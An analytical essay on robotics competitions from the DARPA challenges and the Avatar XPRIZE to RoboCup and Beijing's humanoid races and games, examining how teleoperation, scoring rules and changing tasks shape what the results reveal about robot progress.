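Dzieza's *Behind the scenes at the final DARPA Robotics Challenge* describes the 443-pound robot CHIMP spending 15 minutes unhooking its elbow from the steering wheel, then opening a door and falling through it. But CHIMP could get up again, which none of the two-legged robots managed after a fall, and it finished third with all eight tasks done.

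The reels accurately showed that walking robots were unreliable in 2015. Most of the humanoids fell, and many robots needed people to pick them up or free them. But viewers were wrong if they concluded that the robots could do nothing, or that the field would be stuck at that level for long. Boston Dynamics, which built the Atlas robots that fell in Pomona, filmed two of its own Atlases doing backflips six years later.

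### One supervisor underground

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, tightened the limits on human help. Robotics 24/7's *Team CERBERUS and Team Dynamo Win DARPA Subterranean Challenge Final Event* reports that the final took place in the Mega Cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, after three years of rounds in tunnels, urban settings and caves. Each team sent in walking, rolling and flying robots to look for objects such as backpacks, phones and warm mannequins standing in for survivors. A team scored a point when it reported an object's type correctly and its position to within five metres.

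The rules allowed only one person per team, the human supervisor, to see what the robots sent back and give them orders. With six robots in a one-hour run, the supervisor has an average of ten minutes for each, so each robot must work unattended most of the time. Rock also blocks radio, so the robots dropped small relays behind them to extend the network. Beyond its reach, they had to explore on their own and come back with what they had found.

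The Subterranean Challenge was a better test of autonomous navigation than the Robotics Challenge. In the Robotics Challenge, DARPA switched the radio link on and off, which could still give teams a predictable moment to send an order. Underground, a robot could lose contact at any bend, so it always had to be ready to decide for itself where to go next.

Two teams tied for first, each finding 23 of the 40 objects. CERBERUS, an international group of universities and companies, won the $2 million prize on the tie-breaker, which was the time of the last successful report. Even the winner missed 17 objects in an hour, though some were deliberately hard to reach.

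Robots sent back pictures of things they had detected, and the supervisor could decide which to report, so the score still depended on a person's judgement as well as the robots' perception. The robots also had much less physical work to do, since they had to find objects but not pick them up. A forecaster could learn a lot from the result about how well robots explore, but nothing about whether they could turn a valve.

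DARPA ran a parallel contest in simulation. Team Dynamo won it and received $750,000. The software had no human supervisor, but the simulation also left out the burst hoses and worn joints that stop real robots.

### A contest for teleoperation

By contrast, teleoperation was the purpose of the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, sponsored by the Japanese airline ANA. Its organisers wanted machines that would let a person see, touch and work in a distant place. At the final in Long Beach, California, in November 2022, 17 teams attempted ten tasks on a space-themed course. The robots had to travel between stations, talk to a person, flip a switch, pick out a heavy canister by its weight, use a power drill and identify a rough stone by touch.

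The operators were judges who had never used the system before the event and had less than an hour to learn it. Teams therefore could not make up for a bad interface with an expert operator, as teams in the Robotics Challenge could. As a result, the contest mostly measured the robot's body and the equipment that connected the operator to it.

NimbRo, the University of Bonn team that had finished fourth in Pomona, won the $5 million first prize. Its operator wore a headset, controlled the robot's arms and hands with force feedback, and completed all ten tasks in 5 minutes 50 seconds, against a limit of 25 minutes. In 2015 the same group, using its own trained operators, had needed 34 minutes for seven tasks. The tasks were different, so the times cannot measure how much NimbRo improved, but they show how quick a robot can look when a person can see and feel what it is doing without interruption.

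As with Tesla's shirt clip, a success shows that the hardware is good enough for the job. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the operator might have failed where good software would have succeeded, perhaps because of a video delay. The XPRIZE was also stronger evidence than Tesla's bartenders two years later, although people controlled the robots in both. It had published tasks, a time limit and operators from outside the company, and the audience knew who was in control.

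It is not evidence that the robot could do the same work alone. A forecaster who took NimbRo's six minutes as a sign that household robots were close would repeat the mistake some viewers made about the folded shirt.

### The Triage Challenge in 2026

DARPA's latest rescue contest, the Triage Challenge, held its final from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. Triage means deciding which casualties need treatment first. Drones and ground robots had to find injured people, assess them from a distance and pass the results to human medics. The robots could not touch a casualty or move any rubble.

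Violante (2026), in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*, describes the final scenario as a tornado that had just hit an open-air market and left 54 casualties. Some were trapped in collapsed buildings and cellars, others were slumped in cars, and some were walking and asking for help. RoboScout, a team from the University of Maryland, won with drones it had built itself and three four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics. DARPA lists prizes of $1.5 million for RoboScout and $500,000 for the runner-up, DART.

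DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) separate two kinds of human help that earlier contests had mixed together. The software must locate casualties and assess their injuries without any human input, so an operator may not mark a region of an image, take a photograph or confirm a diagnosis that the system suggests. Marking a valve in Pomona, or choosing which pictures to report in Louisville, would have broken this rule. Operators may take over moving the robots, but this counts against them.

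During a run, the controls lie on a table or at a base station with a no-go zone around it. DARPA counts any time a team member spends inside the zone as teleoperation, with a minimum of one second per entry, so a referee doesn't need to decide whether the person steered the robot. Teams could also get around the rule by radio, so DARPA provides or monitors the radios, and a team that uses them to describe the course or the casualties loses its run.

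To reach the lanes where robots worked with medics, a team had to be among the top four in the earlier rounds and run autonomously for at least 60% of each qualifying run. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage*, the public description of the final, describes this as passing the earlier rounds "at full autonomy". But a team could steer for six minutes of a 15-minute run and still meet the 60% requirement. Time is also an imperfect measure of how much an operator helped, because thirty seconds of steering a drone through a broken window may matter more than ten minutes of autonomous flight over a field.

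The earlier rounds, called gates, tested one ability at a time. For the gate that tested finding people, DARPA divided the run into T intervals of five seconds. With C casualties on the course, and with L the number found and K the number of false alarms by the end of each interval, the score was

100 × (sum of L − 0.5K over all intervals) / (C × T).

On a course with 20 casualties, a robot loses 2.5 points for a false alarm in the first five seconds. The formula rewards speed, which makes sense when people are bleeding, but it can give very different robots the same score. A robot that finds half the casualties immediately and no others scores 50, as does one that finds all of them halfway through the run.

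DART won three of the four gates in the final, for finding casualties, rapid triage and detailed assessment of injuries. RoboScout won the fourth, for measuring heart and breathing rates from a distance. In DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events*, DART also has the highest total among the robot teams in both 2024 and 2025. A forecaster looking for the team with the best robots might therefore choose DART, even though RoboScout won the largest prize.

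The order may have changed for at least two reasons. The championship tested how well the machines and medics worked together, and only half of its basic score depended directly on how fast and accurately the machines found and classified casualties. The rest depended on whether the medics reached severely injured people in time and sent the right ones for evacuation. The championship was also a much smaller sample than three years of results, so luck may have played a part.

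Many of these systems were unreliable at the earlier events. Of the 11 robot teams in 2024, five scored on only one of their three courses and one didn't score at all. In 2025, DART led by a wide margin on one course but came fourth on the night course, where Coordinated Robotics and UAS-DTU did best. DARPA changed the tasks and the scoring each year, so the totals cannot show how fast the field improved.

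DARPA awarded the grand prize for the "most lives saved" on the medics' lane. Its five measures compare the teams' systems with one another, and none compares the medics with a similar group working without robots. The contest can therefore identify the most helpful entry, but a hospital or army deciding whether to buy such a system would also need to know how many of the 54 casualties the medics would have reached in time without it.

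## RoboCup and the value of a yearly contest

DARPA's contests each ended after a few events. RoboCup, an international tournament best known for robot football, has been running since 1997. Its founders set a goal of having a team of humanoid robots beat the human world champions by 2050. According to RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026), they chose football because chess seemed too abstract. The computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it did not have to see, run or keep its balance. The 2026 event in Incheon, South Korea, had 364 teams from 45 countries and regions, according to the Chinese newspaper report *2026机器人世界杯收官* (陈, 2026).

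Scores from RoboCup's many editions don't directly measure progress, because the organisers keep making the tasks harder. A team that scores the same two years running may have improved a lot.

### Players without operators

The founders wanted to test whether machines could perceive, decide and move by themselves, and a remote-controlled team would mostly test its human operators. Some early entrants could not meet this standard. The first humanoid contest, held in Fukuoka, Japan, in 2002, consisted of penalty kicks, balancing on one leg and a freestyle show. *RoboCup 2014 Humanoid League* (2014) reports that some teams steered their robots to the ball by remote control, and that a goal scored this way counted half.

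Today the humanoids play whole matches autonomously. *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026* (Davidson, 2026) describes how the University of Texas team programmed a goalkeeper and two strikers before the tournament. No operator controlled them during games, so the robots had to find the ball and react to opponents themselves.

RoboCup also has leagues for useful work. In RoboCup@Home, which began in 2006, robots do chores in a furnished flat that the teams first see when they arrive. In one test, a robot enters a room with five strangers, takes drink orders from the three who wave, and fetches the drinks from the kitchen. People may give it instructions by speech or gesture but not with a joystick.

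Robots in the rescue league earn points for each victim they find, and for the quality of their maps, the supplies they deliver and how autonomously they work. Because autonomy is only one source of points, a team with a good operator might match one with better software, which makes a rescue total harder to interpret than a football score.

### Household scores from 2008 to 2014

The household league has the best published record of progress under changing rules. In *RoboCup@Home* (2015), Iocchi, Holz and colleagues analysed seven years of the league's scores. They had helped to run the league, so they knew which rules had changed and why.

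Until 2007, a robot got full points for finishing a task and nothing otherwise. From 2008 the organisers divided each task into phases and estimated how much each phase depended on skills such as navigation or speech recognition. If a phase worth 100 points depended 70% on navigation and 30% on tracking a person, a robot that completed it earned 70 points for navigation and 30 for tracking. A team's score for a skill is then

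points earned for that skill / points available for that skill.

The table gives these scores averaged over all the skills. "Best" uses the highest score any finalist achieved in each skill, so it can combine scores from several teams.

| Year | Rules compared with the year before | Best | Finalists' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | New scoring system | 48.9% | 26.4% |
| 2009 | Little change | 61.5% | 44.4% |
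| 2010 | Much harder | 41.6% | 22.4% |
| 2011 | Little change | 63.3% | 32.5% |
| 2012 | Much harder | 58.2% | 24.8% |
| 2013 | Objects that are harder to recognise | 40.3% | 21.6% |
| 2014 | Little change | 75.2% | 37.8% |

The finalists' average score fell slightly, from 26.4% in 2008 to 24.8% in 2012, but the tests became much harder over those years. In 2008, the "Follow me" test required a robot to follow a person chosen by its own team and dressed in special markers. By 2012, it had to follow a stranger through a crowd and into a lift, in a place it had never seen. The finalists' average for handling objects rose from 1% to 27% over the same period, even though those tests had also become harder.

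The best score for person tracking was 100% every year from 2008 to 2011, even as the organisers made the test harder. They replaced the marked walker with a stranger, moved the test out of the familiar arena, and had people cross between the robot and the person it was following. The score was already at its maximum, so it could not rise to reflect that the robots were handling harder conditions.

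Scores can also change suddenly for reasons unrelated to ability. In mapping, the finalists' average dropped from 92% in 2009 to 10% in 2010, when the organisers moved a test from a mock supermarket to a real shop. That year the best score for recognising gestures rose from 0% to 62%, after the rules made gestures compulsory in one test. Some of that rise probably came from teams working on a skill that had previously earned them no points.

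### Comparing one year with the next

One way to estimate the hidden progress is to count only the years when the rules stayed much the same. The finalists' average rose by 18.0 points in 2009, 10.1 in 2011 and 16.2 in 2014, a total of 44.3. It fell by a total of 32.9 points in the other three years, so the net gain was 11.4 points, about a quarter of the gains made in the years with stable rules.

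This estimate is rough because a percentage point on an easy test is not equivalent to one on a hard test, and the finalists were different teams each year. With only five finalists and each test normally run once, a single broken arm could move the average. Some of the gain in the stable years may have come from teams learning the particular tests. When teams score highly on a skill for many years, Iocchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the teams have found specialised solutions, and they make the tests of that skill harder.

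The organisers of RoboCup@Home adjust the difficulty of its tests to keep scores in a useful range, so the list of rule changes is better evidence of the robots' progress than the scores are. But the league has no numerical measure of difficulty. A committee of experts, usually members of competing teams, judges only whether a new version of a test is harder than the old one.

A better solution is to repeat some old tests every year. Suppose this year's robots score 25% on the new course and 70% on last year's course, where last year's robots scored 30%. The 40-point gain on the old course measures the improvement directly. Iocchi and colleagues mention a speech-recognition contest that reuses test sets from earlier years. Copying a furnished flat and its crowds exactly is much harder than saving a set of recordings, but simpler physical tests are easy to rebuild. Winfield and Studley (2023),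 in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, point out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes its obstacle courses for mobile robots from wood, so they are cheap to copy.

A 5–0 win shows only that one football team was much better than another, so measuring progress from year to year requires old opponents more than old courses. RoboCup's simulated football leagues can run hundreds of matches between a new program and the best existing one. In physical football, a league could run last year's winning software on this year's robots if the robots were the same model.

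### The same robot for every team

For more than 17 years, RoboCup's Standard Platform League required every team to use the Nao, a small humanoid from the French company Aldebaran. B-Human, a team run jointly by the University of Bremen and the German AI research institute DFKI, called the Nao "exhausted" as a platform, especially for research on movement, in its *Open Research Challenge* (2025). RoboCup merged the league with its Humanoid League in 2026. In the new Middle Division, all 16 teams used the K1, a robot made by Booster Robotics of Beijing that is about a metre tall and weighs about 20 kilograms.

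Every team in the division has the same motors and cameras, so a large gap in results comes mainly from software. B-Human won all eight of its matches in 2026, scoring 73 goals and conceding 3. DFKI's *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) attributes the advantage to movements for running, shooting and getting up that B-Human had trained itself, while many rivals used the manufacturer's. DFKI is describing its own team, but the explanation fits a division with identical hardware.

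Robots of the same model can still differ. UT Austin Villa owned two Booster robots and had to borrow a third for three-a-side games. The borrowed robot had different cameras and firmware, and the team spent much of its first two days adapting its software to that robot and to the larger field.

Breakdowns can also decide a match. At a tournament in Beijing in 2025, a joint team from Leipzig and Dortmund led 9–0 at half-time against Tech United, a Dutch team using the same model of robot. HTWK Robots (2025), the Leipzig part of the winning team, wrote on its blog that Tech United's robots wouldn't work and that the Dutch team had to leave its side of the field empty for nearly the whole half.

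### How portable is the software?

The team from the university HTWK Leipzig had used Naos since 2009. It received its first K1s in April 2025, moved its Nao software onto them, and won RoboCup's "Kid Size" title that July, beating TH-MOS, a team from Tsinghua University in Beijing, 11–0 in the final. heise online's *RoboCup* (2025) notes that TH-MOS also used K1s, so the choice of robot cannot explain the score.

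The win was therefore also evidence that the software was portable, since a program written for one robot became a champion on another in about three months. HTWK Leipzig (2025) reported that its other team, still using Naos, narrowly lost in the quarter-finals of the Standard Platform League. The two results are not a fair comparison of the robots, because the teams played different opponents in different leagues.

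The move was also incomplete. *HTWK Robots* (Tilgner, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's plans to replace Booster's ball-detection software and to go beyond the walking and other movements that Booster supplies. This suggests that the parts that moved most easily were those that decide where to go and what to do, while the manufacturer provided much of the seeing and walking. Tilgner is listed as affiliated with Booster, so the team probably also had unusually good access to advice.

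B-Human's experience was similar. Its engineers adapted most of their Nao software to Booster's larger robot, the T1, in 2025, but by the 2026 season they had replaced every movement and trained a new network to detect balls and robots. B-Human's *Change Log 2026* (2026) describes a smaller problem with detecting the referee's whistle. The team had trained its whistle detector on sound recorded at 22 kilohertz, but the K1's microphones record at 16, so the software now converts the sound first.

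Portable software and commercially available robots also change who competes. The competition UT Austin Villa entered grew from four teams in 2025 to 22 in 2026. The team finished fourth in 2026, which would have been last place a year earlier. A team's rank is therefore no better a measure of progress than its score, unless the number and quality of its opponents stay the same.

### The 2026 results

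| Division at RoboCup 2026 | Winner | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Invic, Wuhan University | 6–3 against Hamburg Bit-Bots |
| Middle | B-Human, Bremen | 6–0 against HTWK Robots |
| Large | Hephaestus, Tsinghua University | 6–2 against CAU Mountain&Sea |

All three winners used Booster robots, as did 38 of the 59 humanoid teams, according to The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* (2026). Because most teams used Booster robots, any one winner would probably have used them even if they gave no advantage. If the winners had been picked at random, all three would have been Booster teams about 27% of the time.

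The full list of scores in RoboCup's *Results 2026* (2026) is more informative than the names of the winners. In the Small Division, CAU Mountain&Sea from China Agricultural University won all five of its seeding matches, including a 5–2 win over Hamburg. It then lost the semi-final to Hamburg 3–0 and finished fourth. Invic lost to Hamburg 2–1 in the seeding round but beat it in the final. These teams were close enough for the order of the matches to matter, whereas B-Human would probably have won the Middle Division under almost any format.

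Pumas, the team at the bottom of the Large Division, played four matches without scoring. Six of the division's 44 seeding matches ended 0–0, so a highlights video of Hephaestus would give a poor idea of how the division as a whole played.

RoboCup's milestone in 2026 was its first eleven-a-side match between humanoids, which B-Human won 4–0 against HTWK Robots on 5 July. The match lasted only one half, and RoboCup announced no match against people that year. B-Human had to write a faster method of assigning players to positions, because its usual one was too slow for ten outfield robots. A program that tried every possible assignment would have to check 24 for four players and about 3.6 million for ten.

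RoboCup said after the match that it was "more than halfway on the path to the 2050 goal". That is true in years, since 29 of the 53 have passed, but it doesn't measure ability, because no robot team has yet played a comparable match against good human players. Such a match would also need robots that people can safely tackle.

In August B-Human won two more titles in Beijing, at competitions held during the World Humanoid Robot Games, a multi-sport event for humanoids. DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026) reports that the team beat HTWK Robots in both finals, 9–0 and 13–3. B-Human scored at nearly the same rate in each, about 0.45 goals per minute in the 9–0 match, which lasted 20 minutes, and 0.43 in the 13–3 match, which lasted 30.

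The fields in Beijing were larger than at earlier RoboCup tournaments, and the two competitions had slightly different rules, so B-Human's software worked under more than one set of conditions. B-Human beat HTWK Robots in five competitive matches that year, including at the German Open in March, by a combined 42 goals to 5. HTWK won one match against B-Human in March, in the Large Division.

### Is football a toy problem?

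A critic could say that robots kicking a ball on a flat field have little to do with useful work, since football players don't need to pick up a glass, open a door or understand a request. Holz, Ruiz del Solar and colleagues (2014), who worked on the household league, RoboCup@Home, described football as a highly complex task in a simplified environment. They said the household league had instead started with simple tasks in a realistic environment.

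RoboCup replies that the game is an environment for research on vision, walking, learning and teamwork. Zhao Weichen, a vice president of Booster, told China Daily (2025) that skills such as navigation and decision-making could carry over from football to daily life. Booster sells the robots, so Zhao has a commercial interest in promoting that view.

The reply is convincing for some abilities. A robot that chases a ball among opponents and gets up after a fall demonstrates some movement and vision skills that would help it in a warehouse, but almost nothing about how well it can use its hands. NimbRo, the Bonn group that won the Avatar XPRIZE in 2022, is an encouraging case because it had earlier demonstrated tool use and three-dimensional object tracking in RoboCup@Home. But this example was picked for its success, and the group's experience came from the household league, so it does little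 to support the case for football.

Teams also write software for the rules of the game. For a few seconds after a B-Human robot takes a free kick, the team's software discourages that robot from touching the ball again, because the rules forbid it. This is harmless, since human players have to learn the same rule. Preparing too closely for familiar conditions is a more serious problem. UT Austin Villa's robots had trouble locating themselves and finding the ball on the larger field in Incheon, and at free kicks they kept trying to pass even when they had no teammates on the pitch.

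The teams also help write the rules. The Humanoid League's committee was partly elected by them, and RoboCup took their votes and feedback into account. RoboCup is therefore less independent of its entrants than DARPA was. Committee members know what is technically possible, which helps them set challenging tests, but they may avoid tests that nobody can pass. Iocchi and colleagues acknowledge that the household league left out stairs and hard-to-reach objects, and simplified its tests in public places to avoid problems the committee considered unsolvable at the time.

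The organisers' best defence against specialisation is a test that teams cannot rehearse. In 2010 the household league introduced one in which a computer generates a random command, such as finding a person and following them, and a referee reads it to the robot. Some commands contain mistakes, like a request for an object that isn't there. From 2010 to 2014, the finalists' average score for "cognition", the skill this test measures, was between 3% and 24%, and every year it was below their average across all skills.

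## Humanoid races and athletic games

Running has produced some of the most quoted numbers about humanoid robots, partly because anyone can compare a race time with last year's race or with a human record, whereas a football score depends on the opponent. Beijing hosts the best-known races. It held half-marathons for humanoids in April 2025 and April 2026, and the World Humanoid Robot Games in August of both years. B-Human won its two football titles at the 2026 Games. The organisers adjusted some robots' times to favour autonomy, so a few of the quoted numbers differ from the measured times.

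### Two half-marathons

Beijing E-Town, a government-run technology district, held the first half-marathon for humanoid robots on 19 April 2025. Twenty teams took part, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025). Tiangong Ultra, a 1.8-metre robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre, won in 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, a jogger's pace.

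Most of the 21 robots in Beijing's 2025 half marathon did not finish. Yang and Li (2026), in *Robots outrun humans at Beijing half marathon*, count six finishers. Bloomberg's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025) gives four, counting only robots that finished within the four-hour limit. Yang and Li also recall engineers running after their robots with computers in their hands.

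| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | About 20 | More than 100 |
| Winner | Tiangong Ultra | Lightning, made by Honor |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Average speed | 7.9 km/h | 25.1 km/h |

The 2026 winner also beat the human record of 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set a month earlier at an average of 22.1 km/h. The organisers had added slopes and curves to the course since 2025, so the robots probably improved more than their times did. Honor, a smartphone maker, had moved into robots only about a year before.

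Yang and Li report a record completion rate for 2026 but give no figure. There had been only one earlier race, and at most 30% of the robots finished it, so even a 35% rate would have been a record.

The bigger field made a fast winner more likely, but luck explains little of this result, since Honor's robots took the top three places and finished within about three minutes of one another.

### The fastest robot did not win

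Another Honor robot, which a person steered by remote control, finished the course in 48:19 but lost to the autonomous robot, which took 50:26. To favour autonomous entrants, the organisers multiplied remote-controlled robots' times by a coefficient, which Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026) gives as 1.2. This raised the remote-controlled robot's time to about 57:59, while the autonomous robot's time was unchanged.

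Although the remote-controlled robot ran the course two minutes faster than the winner, it therefore lost by more than seven and a half minutes. It would have had to finish in 42:02 to tie. It also missed the podium, since Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) gives times of about 51 and 53 minutes for the two autonomous robots behind the winner.

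The two Honor robots also give a rough idea of how much autonomy slows a robot down. The autonomous one took 4% longer than the remote-controlled one, and the rules compensated for a gap of up to 20%. One pair of robots is a tiny sample, but if the gap is typical, a strong team had little reason to choose remote control.

Officials ranked the robots by net time, which runs from each robot's own start, so spectators could not have worked out the ranking by watching the finish line. Robots set off 30 seconds apart, so with a hundred of them the last would start about 50 minutes after the first. The remote-controlled robot was the first to leave and the first to arrive, according to CGTN (2026), China's state-run international broadcaster.

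### What "autonomous" covered

Autonomous teams made up 38% of those registered in March 2026 and about 40% on race day. Autonomous here means that nobody steered the robots. The robots used cameras and other sensors to work out where they were, plan a path and avoid obstacles.

The robots did not have to find their way through an unfamiliar place, however. Beijing Municipal Government (2025) announced four months ahead that each team would get a dedicated helper whose services included mapping the course. A week before the race, the organisers held a full-scale overnight rehearsal that covered route navigation, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026). Barriers kept the human runners in a separate lane. The teams in DARPA's desert race, by contrast, received their route two hours before the start.

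People also looked after the robots along the way. A judge followed each one in a golf cart and recorded rule violations, penalties and battery swaps. Li (2026) reports that the rules allowed human intervention for autonomous teams in only four situations. Operators of remote-controlled robots had to stay in their vehicles unless they absolutely had to get out.

"Autonomous" in this race therefore meant that the robot ran and steered by itself on a course its team could map and rehearse, with a crew on hand to service it. That is a much stronger claim than Tesla could make for the robot bartenders at its 2024 party. But the battery swaps matter in comparisons with Kiplimo, who ran on the energy he carried and what he drank. A complete account of what the winner can do would include the judge's count of swaps and interventions.

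### Which robot fell near the finish

An Honor robot hit a barrier near the end of the 2026 race, fell, and finished after people helped it up, but reporters disagree about which Honor robot it was. RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, reported that it was the winner, which finished in 50:26, and that it hit the railing metres from the line. Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) gives the same account and credits it to the New York Times.

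Yang (2026), in *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon*, also describes the robot that fell as the winner, but adds that it led from the beginning. That detail fits the remote-controlled robot better, because it set off and crossed the line first.

The confusion probably comes from the names. Honor's robots share the Chinese name 闪电, which reporters transliterated as "Shandian" or translated as "Lightning" or "Flash". Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, uses Shandian for the autonomous robot and Lightning for the remote-controlled one, as if they were different names. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) calls both the winner and a remote-controlled robot Flash.

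The robot that fell was more likely the winner, because the two clearest reports link the fall to the time of 50:26, but the shared name could have misled both. If so, the fastest autonomous half-marathon included an intervention. Under the rules of DARPA's 2015 rescue contest, which added ten minutes for a reset, the winner's time would have been 60:26, behind Honor's next robot and slower than the human record.

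The fall also affects the estimate of reliability. A half-marathon takes about 10,500 steps if each step covers two metres, which is a guess. By the rule for failure-free runs, a robot that finishes without falling probably has a fall rate below one in 3,500 steps. One fall raises that bound to about one in 2,200. Even the higher rate is impressive for a two-legged robot running at 25 km/h.

### The World Humanoid Robot Games

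The first World Humanoid Robot Games, in August 2025, brought 280 teams from 16 countries to the speed-skating hall built for Beijing's Winter Olympics. Many of the robots were remote-controlled. Oitzman (2025), in *Inaugural World Humanoid Robot Games step into the spotlight*, notes that most social media comments on the running and boxing were about the operators with their joysticks and tablets. He thinks the field would probably have been much smaller if the organisers had admitted only autonomous robots. The Associated Press's *Photos of Beijing's World Humanoid Robot Games* describes people holding, lifting and separating robots, and two people carrying one out.

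The published winning time in the 100 metres, 21.50 seconds, was an adjusted time. The rulebook for the first Games, the World Humanoid Robot Games Organizing Committee's *2025世界人形机器人运动会比赛规则* (2025), multiplied the times of autonomous robots by 0.8 and left remote-controlled times unchanged, so the autonomous winner took about 26.9 seconds. Yu (2025), in *Humanoid Robots Sprint in Beijing*, reports that two remote-controlled Unitree H1 robots finished in 22.08 and 24.53 seconds. These times are consistent with Oitzman's observation that the winner physically finished third.

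The choice of coefficient decided the gold medal. If remote-controlled robots' times had instead been multiplied by 1.2, as in the half-marathon, the faster H1 would have won with 26.5 seconds to Tiangong's 26.9. The 0.8 rule let an autonomous robot take 25% longer than a remote-controlled rival and still tie, compared with 20% in the half-marathon.

In 2026 the Games grew to 666 teams, and the times fell sharply.

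| Event | Winner, 2025 | Best reported, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 26.9 s (published as 21.50) | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03, remote-controlled | 39.7 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40, remote-controlled | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |

Headlines gave several figures for the 2026 sprint because the record fell repeatedly during the five days. A Tiangong Ultra ran 9.39 seconds in a heat on 22 August, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Robots of the same model ran 8.86 seconds on 25 August and 8.64 in the final the next day, according to Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again* (2026). A time of 9.32 seconds for Honor's Lightning also circulated, but Majumdar (2026), in *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record*, identifies it as a practice run, which, like a company's video, may be the best of many attempts.

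The consistency of these times suggests that they were not the result of a single lucky race. In a year, the time robots needed to cover the distance fell from 26.9 to 8.64 seconds, less than a third of what it had been. Most comparisons start from 21.50 seconds instead, which gives a smaller improvement.

### Which events required autonomy in 2026

For 2026 the organisers largely replaced the coefficient with a requirement for full autonomy. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) applies this requirement to all track events and sports except "the 100m and 400m hurdle races". Both exempt races are hurdles, since Beijing Municipal Government (2026) had announced in April that the ordinary 100 metres would be fully autonomous, and an official repeated this at a news conference. The flat races, including the record sprint, therefore had no operators.

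Hurdles are probably the track event that tests a robot's perception most, because the robot has to see each barrier and time its steps to clear it. It makes sense that the organisers still allowed human help in that event.

In the Games' 21 contests of work, such as hotel service, the organisers encouraged autonomy but did not require it in all of them. Reuters' *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026) cites Huawei, a technology partner of the Games, as saying that more than 40% of all events required full autonomy. If all 30 sports events except the hurdles had required it, the share would have been about 55%. Huawei's figure is consistent with that but lower than expected, and some sports may have had exemptions that the city's summary left out.

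The rules also set a fairly low bar for full autonomy. The 2025 rulebook defined it as completing the event with no human input after the start command, so a dance routine that engineers scripted in advance qualifies. In a sprint, the robot's main decision is how to stay in its lane, and the 2025 rules allowed some error even in that. The organisers left an empty lane on each side of every runner, and a robot that strayed into one on the straight received no time penalty as long as it didn't disturb another robot.

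Unitree's remote-controlled H1 robots won the 400 and 1,500 metres in 2025. A year later, autonomous robots ran both distances in less than half the time. Remote control may soon be a handicap for such fast robots, because an operator cannot run alongside a robot moving at 10 metres per second, and the robot travels 2.5 metres in the quarter-second a person takes to react.

### After the finish line

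In 2026, several robots in the 100-metre final, including the winner, had trouble stopping and crashed into a padded barrier beyond the line. Sparks flew, and staff sprayed the robots on the ground with fire extinguishers. An Associated Press photograph shows officials putting out a fire on one of them. People carried nearly all the runners away on stretchers.

The short stopping distance in the hall was partly to blame. Reuters reports that the mat stood several metres behind the finish line. To stop from 11.6 metres per second within five metres, a robot has to slow down at about 13 metres per second squared, which is more than the acceleration of gravity and probably more than the grip of rubber soles allows. Human sprinters avoid the problem by jogging on round the bend. A robot that doesn't brake hits the mat as fast as if it had fallen nearly seven metres.

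The teams also had little reason to work on braking. Under the 2025 rulebook, a robot's time is final when its torso reaches the line, and nothing after that affects the ranking, so engineers can devote all of the robot's weight and training to speed. The sprint time is therefore good evidence of top speed but no evidence that anybody could use that speed safely. A robot that needs a stretcher after running for ten seconds is far from ready for a factory. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* says the record-breakers "likely couldn't survive in the real world".

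### Why the times fell so quickly

Much of the improvement came from hardware. Wei Jiaxing, a spokesman for the Tiangong team, said the problems it had solved for the 2025 half-marathon included joints that heat up on long runs (Wenxuecity's *天工Ultra”夺得机器人马拉松冠军* (2025)). An electric motor's heat rises roughly with the square of the torque it produces, so a design that needs 20% less torque generates about 36% less heat. The robot can then run harder before its motors must slow down to avoid overheating.

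Honor addressed the same problem with a liquid-cooling system it developed largely in-house. It also built its robot with legs about 95 centimetres long, modelled on those of elite human runners. Longer legs cover more ground per step, so the joints can move more slowly at the same running speed.

Another cause is that engineers can train a running robot mostly in simulation, where the software earns a reward for moving forward and staying upright. This works well when the simulation resembles reality, which is possible for running because the designers know the robot's weight and motors precisely, and a track is hard, flat and the same at every step. Beijing's road course had slopes, curves and manhole covers, but it too stayed still as the robots ran.

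Companies could also borrow parts and methods from older robots. Li describes a humanoid that the Chinese company Zhishen Technology built for the 2026 half-marathon in a little over two months. Its 12 joint motors and much of its running software came from the company's mass-produced four-legged robots. Humanoids often have 12 motors in their legs alone, so this runner probably had no powered arms.

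That example shows why race results are weak evidence of how well robots handle objects. Hands need many more joints than legs in much less space, and the objects they handle are much harder to simulate than a track. Time alone is also a poor measure of handling, since a robot that folds a shirt quickly may have folded it badly.

Several people in the industry agree. Jonathan Hurst, the co-founder of Agility Robotics, told the Associated Press that true progress would show in warehouses and factories where humanoids "do work autonomously for hours". He may have an interest in saying so, since Agility sells warehouse robots and doesn't race them. Yu Chao, who runs the robot maker Lumos Robotics, told Reuters that "simply running and jumping does not improve efficiency". Yu had nothing obvious to gain from belittling the Games, and he also praised them for helping to improve hardware. The roboticist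 Alan Fern, quoted by Smithsonian magazine, thinks the half-marathon reflects China's robot manufacturing more than any scientific advance.

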